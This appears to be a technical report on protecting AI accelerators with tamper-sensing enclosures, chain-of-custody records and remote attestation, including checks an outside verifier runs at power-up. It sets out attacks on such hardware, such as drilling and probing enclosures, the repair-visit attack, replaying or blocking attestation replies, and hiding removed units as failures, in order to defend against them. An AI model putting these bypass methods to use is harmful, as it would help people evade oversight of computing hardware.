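For 128-bit security, a common target in cryptography, the minimum is 459 cells of three bits each. This assumes that the drill destroys 18% of the cells, that the attacker reads the rest from a wire inside, and that the owner's key recovery fails no more than once in a million starts. The 459 cells hold 1,377 raw bits, more than ten times as many as the key. The approximate formula behind the minimum shows where the others go:

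$$k \approx nC - \sqrt{nV}\,Q^{-1}(\varepsilon)$$

Here *k* is the number of secure bits and *n* is the number of cells. *C* is the average number of bits per cell that the owner can read and the attacker cannot. It is 0.536, slightly less than 18% of three bits because the owner's readings are noisy. *V* measures how much the number of such bits varies from cell to cell, and is about 1.33. The last factor converts the permitted failure rate *ε* into a number of standard deviations, which is 4.75 for a rate of one in a million.

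The attacker reads 82% of the raw bits, about 1,130, which leaves *nC*, or 246 bits. The second term subtracts another 117, and the remaining 129 are just enough.

The 117 bits are a safety margin for variation in how many cells the drill destroys. In the model, each cell has an 18% chance of being destroyed, so the drill destroys 83 cells on average but sometimes far fewer, and the key has to stay secure even then. A real drill in a known layout would destroy about the same number every time. Maringer and Hiller acknowledge that the model is an approximation in this respect, but still consider their results fairly accurate. If the number never varied, the minimum would probably be closer to 240 cells, which is still more than existing enclosures have.

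Meeting the minimum does not guarantee that a suitable code exists. Maringer and Hiller prove that one exists for 1,508 cells of three bits, or 1,399 cells of two bits, but they do not construct it. Coarser rounding therefore needs slightly fewer cells, and it is also safer against an attacker with better instruments than the owner's. Such an attacker could measure the surviving electrodes directly many times and average out the noise, and this extra precision helps more when the intervals are finer.

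Adding electrodes of the same width is a poor way to get more cells. A cover with 32 electrodes in each layer would have 512 cells, but a hole that cut one electrode in each layer would spoil only 47 of them, or 9%. If the drill destroys 10% of the cells, the minimum number of cells rises from 459 to 850. Narrower tracks work better because the same drill cuts more electrodes. Some manufacturers can already make tracks a quarter as wide as those on the cover.

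### Protecting the key once it exists

Petrie and Aarne say that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running unit. The cover's controller is faster, measuring all 128 values in about 38 milliseconds, or 384 milliseconds if it takes each reading ten times to reduce noise. Even 38 milliseconds is slower than active sensing, but the unit only has to derive the key at startup. The live alarm then takes over, and it checks for broken tracks faster than the controller can take a full measurement.

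A more serious weakness is that the key passes through wires and registers every time the unit derives it. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could read it there with very fine probes, or with a laser that senses voltages inside a chip. *ioPUF+ (2025)*, a PUF design for small connected devices, partly addresses this because the key exists only while the device has power, when active sensors can guard it.

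The danger is greatest just after power-up, because an attacker who drilled the enclosure while the unit was off can have a probe in place before the alarm starts. Maringer and Hiller assume this, and allow the attacker one complete reading before the unit detects the damage and locks itself. If the unit can retry after a failed start, the attacker may get several readings. Some retries are still worth allowing. With one failure per million starts, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators that restart weekly would have about five failures a year, and most of those units would probably work on the second attempt.

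Petrie and Aarne consider using a PUF that produces many different keys, so the unit doesn't expose the same one repeatedly. This doesn't help with stored data, because the unit needs the same key each time it decrypts the data. They also suggest placing the sensitive wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF. For an accelerator, that probably means deriving the key in a small chip directly under the most densely covered part of the enclosure.

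An attacker can also cut the power to a running unit and try to read the key from memory before it fades. Immler and colleagues note that the unit needs enough stored energy to erase its secrets when this happens. A capacitor would be enough, since it has to supply power only for a moment.

### Giving each unit its own secret

An accelerator that has lost its key can no longer prove its identity or decrypt model weights meant for it, but it may still be able to compute. To prevent that, the maker has to encrypt something the accelerator cannot run without, so that losing the key makes the hardware useless.

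*B-TREPID* encrypts the firmware, which is the obvious choice, but every accelerator of the same model normally runs the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain it only once to unlock every opened unit, and that a single rogue manufacturer employee could leak it. After such a leak, encrypting the firmware would no longer protect the accelerators, however good their enclosures were.

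The encrypted data must therefore differ for each unit. Petrie and Aarne mention the coefficients that a manufacturer tunes for an accelerator. If each die needs its own, a leaked set would unlock only one unit. But an attacker who also had the tuning procedure could work out new coefficients for any unit, so the manufacturer would have to keep the procedure secret or make it very slow to repeat.

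A device key is already unique to each device, which makes it much easier to protect this way. Immler and colleagues combine the key from the cover with a second key inside the chip to form the device's identity. A GPU maker could do the same with the key it already stores in fuses. An attacker who broke through the cover to image the fuses would destroy the cover's key, and could not sign as that GPU with the fused key alone. The enclosure adds no protection if the fused key is accepted on its own anywhere.

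### Fitting the enclosure to an accelerator

All these enclosures protect circuit boards that give off far less heat than an accelerator. The first difficulty in adapting them to accelerators is size. An 8 by 8 cm cover for an accelerator package would have a third of the area of the one that Immler and colleagues tested, so it would hold about 42 cells of the same size. To fit 459, each cell would have to be about one-eleventh as large in area.

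Smaller cells are also less random. Each capacitor on the tested cover is the sum of about 1,800 tiny track crossings, and its random variation grows with the square root of the number of crossings. With 11 times fewer crossings, the typical difference between neighbours would fall from 30 femtofarads to about 9. Each cell would then hold roughly 2.5 bits instead of 4.2, less than the three bits used in the 459-cell calculation. Thinner tracks would recover some of this by fitting more crossings into the same area.

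Heat rules out the simplest arrangement, a cover between the dies and the cooling plate. The temperature difference needed to push heat through a flat layer is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,d}{k\,A}$$

where *P* is the power, *d* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. About 0.13 mm of the cover is plastic, with a conductivity of around 0.2 watts per metre per degree. Two of the largest dies that a factory can print have an area of about 17 cm². Pushing a kilowatt through the plastic above them would take a difference of nearly 400°C.

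The cover would therefore have to enclose the cooling plate, with the coolant pipes passing through the cover, or leave the back of the dies exposed, where an attacker could thin them. Enclosing the plate makes the cover much larger and suits a tray better than a package. Wrapping only a separate security chip would avoid the cooling problem, but then somebody could open the accelerator without destroying the key.

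Even beside the dies, the enclosure would face harsher conditions than any in the tests. The circuit measures currents of a few nanoamperes, which an accelerator switching a kilowatt on and off nearby could disturb. The key derivation could avoid this by running before the dies start work, but the live alarm could not. Restarting straight after heavy use would also be difficult. The enclosure might still be well above the wiretap design's 35°C limit, so the machine might have to cool down before it could recover its key.

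Soldering could be the hardest step for the covers to survive, because it is more than 100 degrees hotter than their ageing tests. Unless their values return to normal afterwards, the maker would have to enrol the enclosure after soldering. That would leave the same gap in protection before the server maker as installing a battery-backed key at that stage.

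## Keeping custody in transport, warehouses and repair

If a maker enrols an accelerator's enclosure only after soldering, the accelerator travels from the packaging plant to the server maker protected only by its box and its handlers. NVIDIA describes no intrusion sensor for its current accelerators, which travel that way on every journey. A thief can also divert a unit without opening it, which no intrusion sensor would detect. To deal with either problem, somebody has to know who had access to each unit, and when.

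Makers of payment HSMs already work under custody rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021), version 4.0 of the card industry's HSM standard, covers a device from manufacture until it reaches the site where a customer first uses it.

### What the payment industry requires

Before dispatch, the maker or reseller must keep the device and its components in an access-controlled area or seal them in tamper-evident packaging. The maker also installs a secret that is unique to the device and that nobody knows, and the receiving site uses it to check that the device is genuine. Unless the device uses an authenticated public-key method, installing the secret requires dual control, meaning that nobody can do it alone.

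In transit, the device must be in tamper-evident packaging, or contain a secret that it erases automatically as soon as anyone tries to alter the device, or both. NVIDIA's fused key could be used to check the device's identity on arrival, but not as the self-erasing secret, because it remains after an intrusion. A battery-backed key like IBM's does meet the requirement for a self-erasing secret, and a key derived from the enclosure has much the same effect.

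The standard also calls for tamper detection on the device and instructions that let the customer check it. If this is not possible, the maker must be able to show an auditor where each device was at any moment during shipping and storage. This fallback should rarely matter for HSMs. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS HSM Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 4.0* (2021) confirm that an HSM without an active tamper response cannot be approved. An accelerator without sensors would depend entirely on the fallback.

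A reseller is responsible for a device from the moment it arrives until the next reseller, or the site of first use, receives it. If a crate disappears between two resellers, the sender is responsible, which gives it a reason to choose its carrier carefully and chase a late delivery. If the companies have not agreed who is responsible, the maker is. Each company that arranges part of the shipping must also make sure its part meets the location rule.

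Finally, the maker of a payment HSM must supply a manual that explains how to record the life of the device's security-related parts, including their whereabouts, repairs, removal from service, and loss or theft. The customer has to keep up this custody record after delivery. ISO's *Financial services* (2024), an international standard for similar devices, also covers inactive periods, repair and destruction.

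The PCI Security Standards Council published version 5.0 of the PCI standard on 18 May 2026 (Malone, *PCI SSC Publishes PCI PTS HSM v5.0*, 2026). The changes it highlights mostly concern cryptography, cloud services and laboratory testing, but it has also moved the rules on handling vulnerabilities into the life-cycle modules. Major versions normally overlap for at least 12 months, so version 4.0 should remain open for new approvals until at least May 2027 (PCI Security Standards Council, *Extension of PCI PTS HSM v4 Security Requirements*, 2026). Even so, accelerator contracts that borrow these clauses should use the wording from version 5.0.

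### From the factory to the warehouse

For an accelerator, the custody record should start at the packaging plant. The first entry needs the serial number, the device's public key, any enrolment measurements, photographs of the package and the number of the seal on its box. The maker should send the seal numbers and photographs separately from the goods, since a thief who intercepts them together can prepare a matching replacement. The PCI council's FAQs contain a similar rule for an HSM's passwords, which must reach a named recipient by another route unless they travel with the device in tamper-evident packaging.

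The most damaging failure at the factory is leaving an accelerator out of the record, because nobody will miss it later. The plant can guard against this by reconciling the number of packages that pass final testing with the number it records and the number it scraps.

At the server maker, workers build packages into boards, boards into trays and trays into racks, so the record has to link each package to its board, tray and rack. Microsoft describes such a system, Project Odyssey, for its Azure cloud. Suppliers upload a signed list of the identities of the security chips in their hardware. Microsoft and its suppliers can check those identities at each stage of assembly, again when the racks reach the data centre, and periodically once the servers are in use. The later checks are meant to detect a swapped motherboard.

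Microsoft protects the list with an append-only ledger, a database in which users can add entries but cannot change old ones without leaving cryptographic evidence. This guards against an insider who wants to alter past entries. It does not detect an entry that was false when the supplier made it. It also does not detect that someone has opened a genuine board and closed it again, because the board still has the right identity.

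When a carrier collects a crate, both sides should sign for the number of units, the seal numbers, the time, the route and the expected arrival date. That date limits how long a theft can go unnoticed.

The carrier's record is weakest between scans. If a depot scans a crate in at six in the evening and out at nine the next morning, the record doesn't cover the 15 hours in between. A tracker can confirm that the crate stayed in the depot, and an intact seal is some evidence that nobody opened it. Customs officers may legitimately break the seal, in which case the record must include their reason and the new seal's number. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the seal and blame customs.

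A seal also has to be hard to copy or remove intact, and the person receiving the crate has to compare it with the number and photograph sent separately. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials, and note that data centres typically have cameras already. They warn that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think an attacker would struggle to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. The difficulty of doing this at scale helps enforce a rule about total computing power, but it does much less to protect a device key, since the attacker may need to open only one crate.

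In a warehouse, the record should include where each crate is, who entered that area and when, and the result of each stock count. Staff usually count boxes, so a box with the right label and the wrong contents can pass every count until someone opens it. An employee who can both reach the goods and edit the record can hide a theft, so the owner should give those two kinds of access to different people, preferably at different companies.

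Honest mistakes make real thefts harder to find. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each change hands six times and staff scan each one every time. If one scan in a thousand is wrong, the record will contain 600 discrepancies, and staff will get used to correcting them without much thought. Scanning sealed racks of 72 instead would cut that to about eight, which is few enough to investigate. But each scan would then depend on a seal protecting 72 accelerators.

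### Inspection on arrival

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives one of the more detailed published accounts of arrival inspection at a data centre. It covers the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Staff inventory each server's components and photograph them at high resolution, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process.

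Apple issues a certificate for the server's key only after these checks, and users' devices do not send data to a server without one. A server that goes missing in transit therefore cannot receive Apple customers' requests. An accelerator maker could likewise treat every unit as untrusted until an inspector at its destination has approved it.

Apple issues certificates in sessions that require members of three separate teams, according to EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026). Each server must pass five checks, including confirmation that it arrived in the state in which it left the factory. Apple also confirms that the HSMs that sign the certificates have not issued any outside these sessions. EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective over the year to April 2026. The audit did not cover physical security at the three companies that rent data-centre space to Apple, so assurance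 for that important part of the custody chain comes from other auditors' reports, which Apple reviews once a year.

Comparing photographs covers a gap in NVIDIA's attestation, which does not check the wiring around the GPU. The comparison should reveal an extra component on the board, but not a change inside the package or anything an attacker added before the first photograph.

The labour would be affordable. At four accelerators to a tray, a fleet of 100,000 fills 25,000 trays. At ten minutes a tray, inspecting them all would take about 4,200 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work. Getting the factory's photographs would be harder. Apple designs the chips and runs the inspections, but a customer who buys through a reseller has nothing to compare a board with unless the maker supplies the images. Smith and Austel's worry about untrained recipients also applies, so the maker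 may need to send its own inspectors or have software compare the pictures.

### Spares

Spare accelerators are easy to neglect because nobody needs them until something breaks. The record should show who opened the storage cage, which spare they took, which failed unit it replaced and where that unit went. If the spares have standby power, the record should also give the date by which each battery must be changed.

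A spare accelerator that passed inspection on arrival may have been tampered with since, especially if it has spent 18 months in a cage. An inspector should reseal it after the first check, look at the seal at every stock count and inspect the unit again before a technician installs it. Keeping spares at the maker's warehouse would avoid much of this work, but every replacement would then take a day or more to arrive.

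### Repair and the maintenance attack

A repair technician has a legitimate reason to open the equipment, which makes repair a good opportunity for an attack. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, describe the VISA security module, which banks used to generate and check customers' PINs. It was a safe containing a small computer, and opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. A service engineer could disable this protection on one visit and take the keys on the next.

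The engineer presumably needs two visits because the first opening erases the keys. The bank then loads new keys, trusting sensors that no longer work, and the engineer takes these on the second visit.

According to Anderson and Kuhn, banks did not see this as a problem, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. Anderson and Kuhn argue that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access. An attacker who has such access can do in one night what the engineer could do only while bank staff watched.

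Anderson (2001), in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, explains that the engineer opened the module to change the battery. Designers then moved the batteries outside the protected part, as on the IBM 4758, so that nothing inside needed servicing. A sealed accelerator package can follow the same principle, because a technician replaces the whole package when it fails. The principle is harder to apply to a sealed tray, because the parts most likely to need replacing are inside it.

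The PCI standard requires controls over repair, and over the inspection and testing that follow, to ensure that nobody has modified the device. Under the council's FAQs, servicing a device returned to its vendor must automatically erase the secret keys that the customer's bank had loaded. After a tamper event, the device itself must prevent further use, rather than rely on a written procedure, until someone has inspected it, reloaded its keys and put it back into service.

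The maintenance attack targets the keys loaded after a repair, so erasing the old keys does not stop it. The defence is to test the sensors before loading new keys. Somebody who took no part in the repair should trigger each sensor, confirm that the accelerator responds and compare the board with its photographs. The maker should issue a new device key only after these checks. If the enclosure is a PUF, the maker should fit a new one and enrol it at its own site, because a repairer who could enrol the old one might include a drilled hole in the new reference.

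The record should also show whether each move was authorised. PCI's shipping requirements establish which company is accountable for a device in transit, but they do not require that company to get approval before moving it. A stricter rule for accelerators would require advance approval specifying the unit, the reason for the move, the destination and an arrival deadline. The receiving site would confirm delivery, and the maker would suspend the key of any unit that left without approval or missed its deadline. A technician could still make an emergency replacement if the failed unit stayed in a sealed cage until its move was approved.

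Repair often involves another company. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators in which repair time depended mainly on an outside firm's servicing schedule. A failed unit may therefore wait for weeks without power, first at the data centre and then at the repair shop. With older hardware, there may be no outside company involved. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), an account of running 128 old NVIDIA V100 GPUs, notes that organisations without vendor support must learn to diagnose and repair the machines themselves or accept replacing more of them. An operator under suspicion that did its own repairs would be opening its own equipment.

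### How many accelerators need replacing

The size of the repair operation depends on a failure rate that nobody has published in quite the right form. The best data come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the total as 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which is in the same package. For a fleet of 100,000, that gives a yearly figure of

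$$\frac{148 + 72}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \times 100{,}000 \approx 9{,}100$$

or about 25 a day. This is probably too high as an estimate of removals, because a GPU that interrupts a job may work again after a reset. In the V100 cluster, 50 of the year's 58 incidents needed no replacement part.

That cluster gives a low estimate. One of its 128 GPUs needed replacing in a year, a rate of 0.8%, which would be about 800 a year in a fleet of 100,000. But because this is based on a single failure, the true rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 4%. Old GPUs that are still working may also be unusually durable.

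*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are the share of eight-GPU servers that fail, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have 3,000 to 7,500 server failures a year, which is between the two figures above. Not all of these failures would involve a GPU.

A custody scheme should therefore have capacity for around 9,000 removals a year, even if the real number turns out to be a few thousand. The number of accelerators passing through repair could be even higher, because if two share a board, each failure sends a working one to repair along with the failed one.

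This uncertainty lets a dishonest operator overstate how many accelerators it removes. Suppose the true removal rate is 4% and the operator reports 9%, which the published evidence doesn't rule out. In a fleet of 100,000, it could sell or hide 5,000 working accelerators a year and list them as broken. The maker can prevent this by supplying each replacement only when the failed unit comes back and its identity matches the record. If the unit is too badly damaged to prove its identity electronically, the maker has to rely on physical marks, such as those in the factory photographs.

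A failed accelerator can still contain a readable fused key. The maker should cancel the key as soon as the unit leaves service. If the unit is beyond repair, somebody should witness the destruction of the die.

### Why larger sealed units need opening more often

The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that one of them will fail. If each fails with probability *p* in a year, independently of the others, the chance that an enclosure with *n* accelerators will need opening is

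$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance of opening in a year, at 0.8% | Chance of opening in a year, at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 4 | 3% | 31% |
| 8 | 6% | 53% |
| 72 | 44% | Over 99% |

The percentages are also the share of the fleet that repairs would expose in a year. At the higher rate, repairs would expose about 9,000 of 100,000 accelerators if each were sealed separately, but about 53,000 if they were sealed in groups of eight, most of which would be in working order.

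Replacing other parts would also require opening a sealed tray, though not a sealed accelerator package. Of the eight devices that failed in the V100 cluster, five were ordinary processors and two were network cards. If an enclosure held eight GPUs and a matching share of the other parts, that cluster's record implies it would be opened once every two years on average, compared with once every 16 years for GPU failures alone.

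Operators could avoid opening enclosures by including spare accelerators and leaving failed ones inside, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. They expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in the grid Google uses for its own chips, where one failed chip complicates routing.

The number of spares needed depends heavily on the failure rate. Suppose a tray needs eight working accelerators for three years and the maker installs ten. If 0.8% of accelerators fail each year, the tray will almost certainly last, but at 9% a year the chance is only 54%, even though the customer has paid for 25% more accelerators. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projected that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to handle GPU failures. But that projection is based on the share of time machines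 are available, so it assumes that failed ones return to service, which never happens in a sealed tray.

Sealing each accelerator separately reduces the exposure from repairs, while sealing the whole tray protects more of the wiring. A maker that wants both could put individually sealed accelerators inside a sealed tray, so a technician who opens the tray to change a network card still can't access the accelerators' keys.

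### Custody when the owner is the suspect

Payment HSMs normally go to a customer who wants them to be secure. If tamper protection is meant to limit or verify what the owner does, the owner has a reason to tamper and cannot be the only one keeping the custody record. Anderson notes that tamper-resistant hardware is used mostly where the parties distrust each other, and gives verifying nuclear treaties as the classic example. Similarly, whoever relies on the custody record can be the one to keep it.

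Apple now does this for some hardware it doesn't own. In June 2026 it announced that it would run some of its AI services in Google's data centres, on servers with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, it also requires attestation based on security chips from at least two independent vendors. Google therefore can't add a server to the service without Apple knowing, though Google's staff still have physical access to the machines.

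A regulator could use the same arrangement, with the maker reporting each unit at the factory and the regulator keeping the ledger. The maker is well suited to hold spares and carry out repairs because it has the photographs and the test equipment. But it wants to keep selling to the customer it is monitoring, so it may be slow to report a large buyer whose failed units do not come back. An independent warehouse company would have less at stake in the sale but would need training to recognise tampering.

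Having several people approve each step protects against a dishonest company only if some of them work for someone else. Apple's three teams can stop a dishonest employee, but if Apple itself wanted to cheat, only the outside observer and the auditor would be in a position to object.

Rival states may not have a custodian they all trust. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for international agreements on AI, although they are discussing who could see inside a developer's AI programme. Counting sealed crates reveals much less, so states might accept inspectors for custody even if they would not let them examine a training run. Each side could put its own seal on every crate, spares cage and repair room, and keep its own copy of the record. Neither side could then open one without breaking the other's seal, and they would not need to agree on a neutral party.

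These arrangements can keep the owner away from unpowered accelerators until installation, and again whenever a unit goes into storage or repair. They work less well for machines installed in the owner's building, where the owner can cut the power at any time. Rack seals and cameras controlled by the inspectors would help there, provided the cameras have their own power supply and send their footage somewhere the owner cannot alter it.

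## Checking an accelerator when power returns

Each time an accelerator's power returns, an outside verifier should decide whether to trust it again, because the operator may have tampered with it. The verifier is a server that the maker or a regulator runs. It compares evidence from the accelerator with the factory's measurements and the custody record.

### The protocol

NVIDIA already offers part of such a check. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, software on the customer's machine collects evidence from the GPU, and a cloud service compares it with reference measurements and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of that result, including whether the reply matches the challenge, the certificates are valid, the firmware and driver match their references, and secure boot and debugging are on. No entry concerns an enclosure, seal or intrusion.

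A full power-up check would add the enclosure and the custody record:

1. When power returns, a small trusted circuit on the accelerator starts, identifies the unit and asks the verifier for a challenge. The rest of the accelerator stays locked.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The accelerator measures its enclosure and uses the readings to recover its device key.
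4. The accelerator signs a reply with that key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the contents of the reply with its references.
6. The verifier looks up whether this unit should be at this site, and switched on, today.
7. The verifier releases the unit, quarantines it or sends an inspector.

The signature in the fourth step is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_K(N \,\|\, U \,\|\, M \,\|\, F \,\|\, s)$$

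where *K* is the device key and the bars mean that the values are joined end to end. *N* is the nonce, *U* the unit's identity, *M* the enclosure readings, *F* the firmware version and *s* the number of times the unit has started. If the server maker switched the unit on twice for testing and *s* is 14, somebody has been using it.

Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good reply, open the unit, and send the recording afterwards. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024), a review of 40 protocols for checking whole networks of devices, describes a variant in which the attacker sets a healthy device's clock forward to collect reports for future dates, then uses them once the device is compromised. A nonce prevents this because nobody can prepare a reply to a random number that does not exist yet. Repeated nonces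 are not a practical concern either. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an old one at about $10^{-25}$, even after 36 trillion uses.

In a data centre with no outside network, staff carry the nonces in and the replies out, so a nonce may have to stay valid for a week instead of a few seconds. The verifier can then confirm only that the unit passed at some point in that week.

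The verifier's decision depends on both the reply and the custody record:

| Reply | Custody record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, normal readings | Complete | Release |
| Valid, normal readings | Broken seal or unexplained gap | Quarantine and inspect |
| Valid, unusual readings | Complete | Repeat at normal temperature, then inspect if the readings are still unusual |
| Invalid signature | Any | Keep locked and return to the maker |
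| Valid | Unit should be in a crate or scrapped | Cancel the key and look for the unit |
| None by the deadline | Any | Suspend the key and look for the unit |

To quarantine an accelerator, the verifier needs to be able to withdraw trust and later restore it. An issuer can already do this with a certificate by putting it on hold instead of revoking it permanently. NVIDIA's attestation result includes a warning when a certificate is on hold.

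### What stays locked

The most valuable secrets can be kept off the accelerator until it passes the check, so that a unit that fails never receives them. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that secrets such as model decryption keys can be sent to the protected virtual machine once it has passed attestation.

The accelerator's ability to compute needs its own lock. In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, a GPU cannot run workloads until the user or the management software sets it to "Ready", and NVIDIA notes that passing attestation does not do this automatically. Google Cloud tells customers to set it again after each reboot. This works for customers protecting their own data, but an operator under suspicion could presumably set the GPU to "Ready" even if attestation failed.

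Petrie proposes a lock that only an outside party can open. It would consist of thousands of small security blocks spread across the die, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block's usage allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce and adds to its allowance only when it receives a licence signed for that nonce. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The signer could withhold licences until the accelerator has passed its power-up check.

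In Petrie's main design, the blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to copy. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100's die. But the blocks must be designed into the chip before manufacture, so they can't protect existing accelerators. They also don't detect intrusion, so they complement the enclosure rather than replace it.

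A verifier could also keep a suspect unit out of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between accelerators and restricting the decryption keys to limit how many can work together. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers can already encrypt this traffic among up to eight GPUs. A verifier that controlled the keys could withhold them until a unit passed the check. Until then, the unit could not join a large training run, even if it could still compute alone.

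Debugging, firmware changes and re-enrolment should stay locked as well, because an attacker could use any of them to alter the evidence for the next check.

### Why a unit's own verdict is weak evidence

Suppose the accelerator stores a bit that means "intact" and includes it in the signed reply. Opening the unit while it is off doesn't change the bit, because no circuit is running to record the intrusion. If a sensor would change the bit at the next start, an attacker with access to the memory can change it back. A key stored in fuses survives the intrusion, so the accelerator still puts a valid signature on the false reply. The signature shows which unit replied, but not whether that unit is intact.

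Comparing measurements in software has the same weakness. The accelerator measures its enclosure, compares the result with a stored reference and reports a pass or fail. An attacker can replace the reference with measurements of the damaged enclosure, alter the program, or disturb the chip during the comparison, as in the attack on secure boot that Petrie and Aarne describe. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that remote attestation protocols generally assume no physical attacker, because defending against one is infeasible in most situations. That assumption is hard to defend for an accelerator that has spent six weeks in shipping, where someone could have had physical access to it.

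Sending the raw readings to the verifier is safer because it keeps the reference out of the attacker's reach. But an attacker could record the readings of the intact enclosure and later feed them to the circuit that signs the reply. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the signature is new, not the measurement. The verifier can make recordings less useful by changing how the unit takes each measurement, as Monfared and colleagues do with random combinations of sensors and frequencies.

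A key that intrusion destroys, like the one in IBM's cards, is much stronger evidence, because even an attacker who controls every circuit in the unit cannot use a key that no longer exists.

Suppose attackers open 100 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000. If the check relies on a stored bit that they know how to reset, all 100 pass. Now suppose the check needs a key that 95% of intrusions destroy, and that 0.1% of untouched units fail for reasons other than tampering. Then 95 of the opened units fail, along with about 100 untouched ones. Almost half of the units that fail have been opened, so each one is worth inspecting properly. The share of opened units among those that pass falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. These rates are illustrative. The most important one is the share of intrusions that destroy the key, and nobody has published a figure for it for an accelerator.

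Flawed firmware can use an intact key to sign false statements. Smith and Weingart's design therefore replaces the card's key pair whenever someone reloads the lowest layer of its rewritable software. The new certificate names the software versions involved, so the verifier can see which versions could have had access to the key and reject any with a known flaw. In a related check, NVIDIA confirms that the firmware identity in the GPU's certificate matches the one in its report.

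### What a valid reply can miss

If an attacker copies the device key without damaging the enclosure, another machine can give valid replies. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could recover attestation keys from commercial confidential-computing systems. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), replied that their protections did not cover such physical attacks.

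Giving each accelerator its own key limits the damage if an attacker compromises one of them. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a protocol, SIMPLE+, in which all devices share the same two keys, so an attacker who physically compromises one device can impersonate the whole network.

The accelerator could also replace its key after every successful check, using the old key to sign the new one, as on the IBM 4758. A stolen copy of the old key would then stop working, unless the thief had already used it to register a new key of their own. In that case the genuine unit would fail its next check, which would expose the theft. This scheme requires rewritable memory inside the enclosure, so it isn't possible with a fused key alone. It also doesn't help if the thief has destroyed the genuine unit, because that unit will never report again.

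An operator could also keep an intact accelerator elsewhere to answer its own challenges while an altered one does the work in its place in the rack. Each unit has its own key, so the intact accelerator can't sign as a different one, but its signature shows only that it took part in the check, not that it is doing the computing. This trick fails if the altered accelerator needs its own licence to run.

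O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that they compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. NVIDIA's attestation result can also list the GPU's connections to the switches in its rack. A verifier could compare these with the record of which package went into which tray, although an altered accelerator might report false connections.

Attestation also misses changes to parts it does not measure. Some neighbouring parts can now attest too. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and a switch chip, and Intel (2026) offers a service that checks NVIDIA GPUs together with the protected virtual machine that uses them. None of these checks would reveal a recording device soldered to the board, so finding one requires an inspection or an enclosure that covers the whole board.

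### When no report arrives

An operator whose accelerator would fail the check has a reason to block the reply. Ahmadi and colleagues list attacks in which an attacker drops every unfavourable report, or delays the request for a report until the attack is over. The verifier should treat a missing reply at least as seriously as one that fails the check, because otherwise an operator could avoid the consequences of tampering by unplugging a network cable.

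Some protocols count a device as compromised if it is offline for longer than a set time, on the assumption that a physical attack takes a device offline for at least that long. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017), in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, say that such attacks typically take from hours to weeks in a specialised laboratory. In their protocol, the devices share a new secret in each time period, and each device needs the previous secret to obtain the next. A device that misses a period is therefore excluded automatically and cannot rejoin.

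A time limit could work for an installed accelerator. The limit might be a few hours, which allows for reboots but not for a visit to a laboratory. Reports would have to be at least that frequent, because with monthly reports an operator could remove a unit for two weeks and return it before anyone noticed. The limit would also miss quick attacks, such as clipping a probe to exposed pins on the board.

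Treating every offline accelerator as compromised does not work for units in crates, because every delivery would be flagged. The verifier instead needs a deadline for checking each unit, based on when it should arrive and when the buyer plans to switch it on. If switch-on is delayed because a building is not ready, the owner should have to ask for an extension and show an inspector the sealed crate. Otherwise, the owner could postpone the check indefinitely.

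Most missed reports will have innocent causes. If 0.5% of 100,000 accelerators miss a monthly report because of network faults or breakdowns, the verifier has 500 cases a month. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer criticise an earlier protocol in which a single lost message could make the entire network appear compromised. HolA, another of the protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed, is more tolerant of missed checks. When a device misses one, HolA contacts it frequently until it responds or has been absent for too long.

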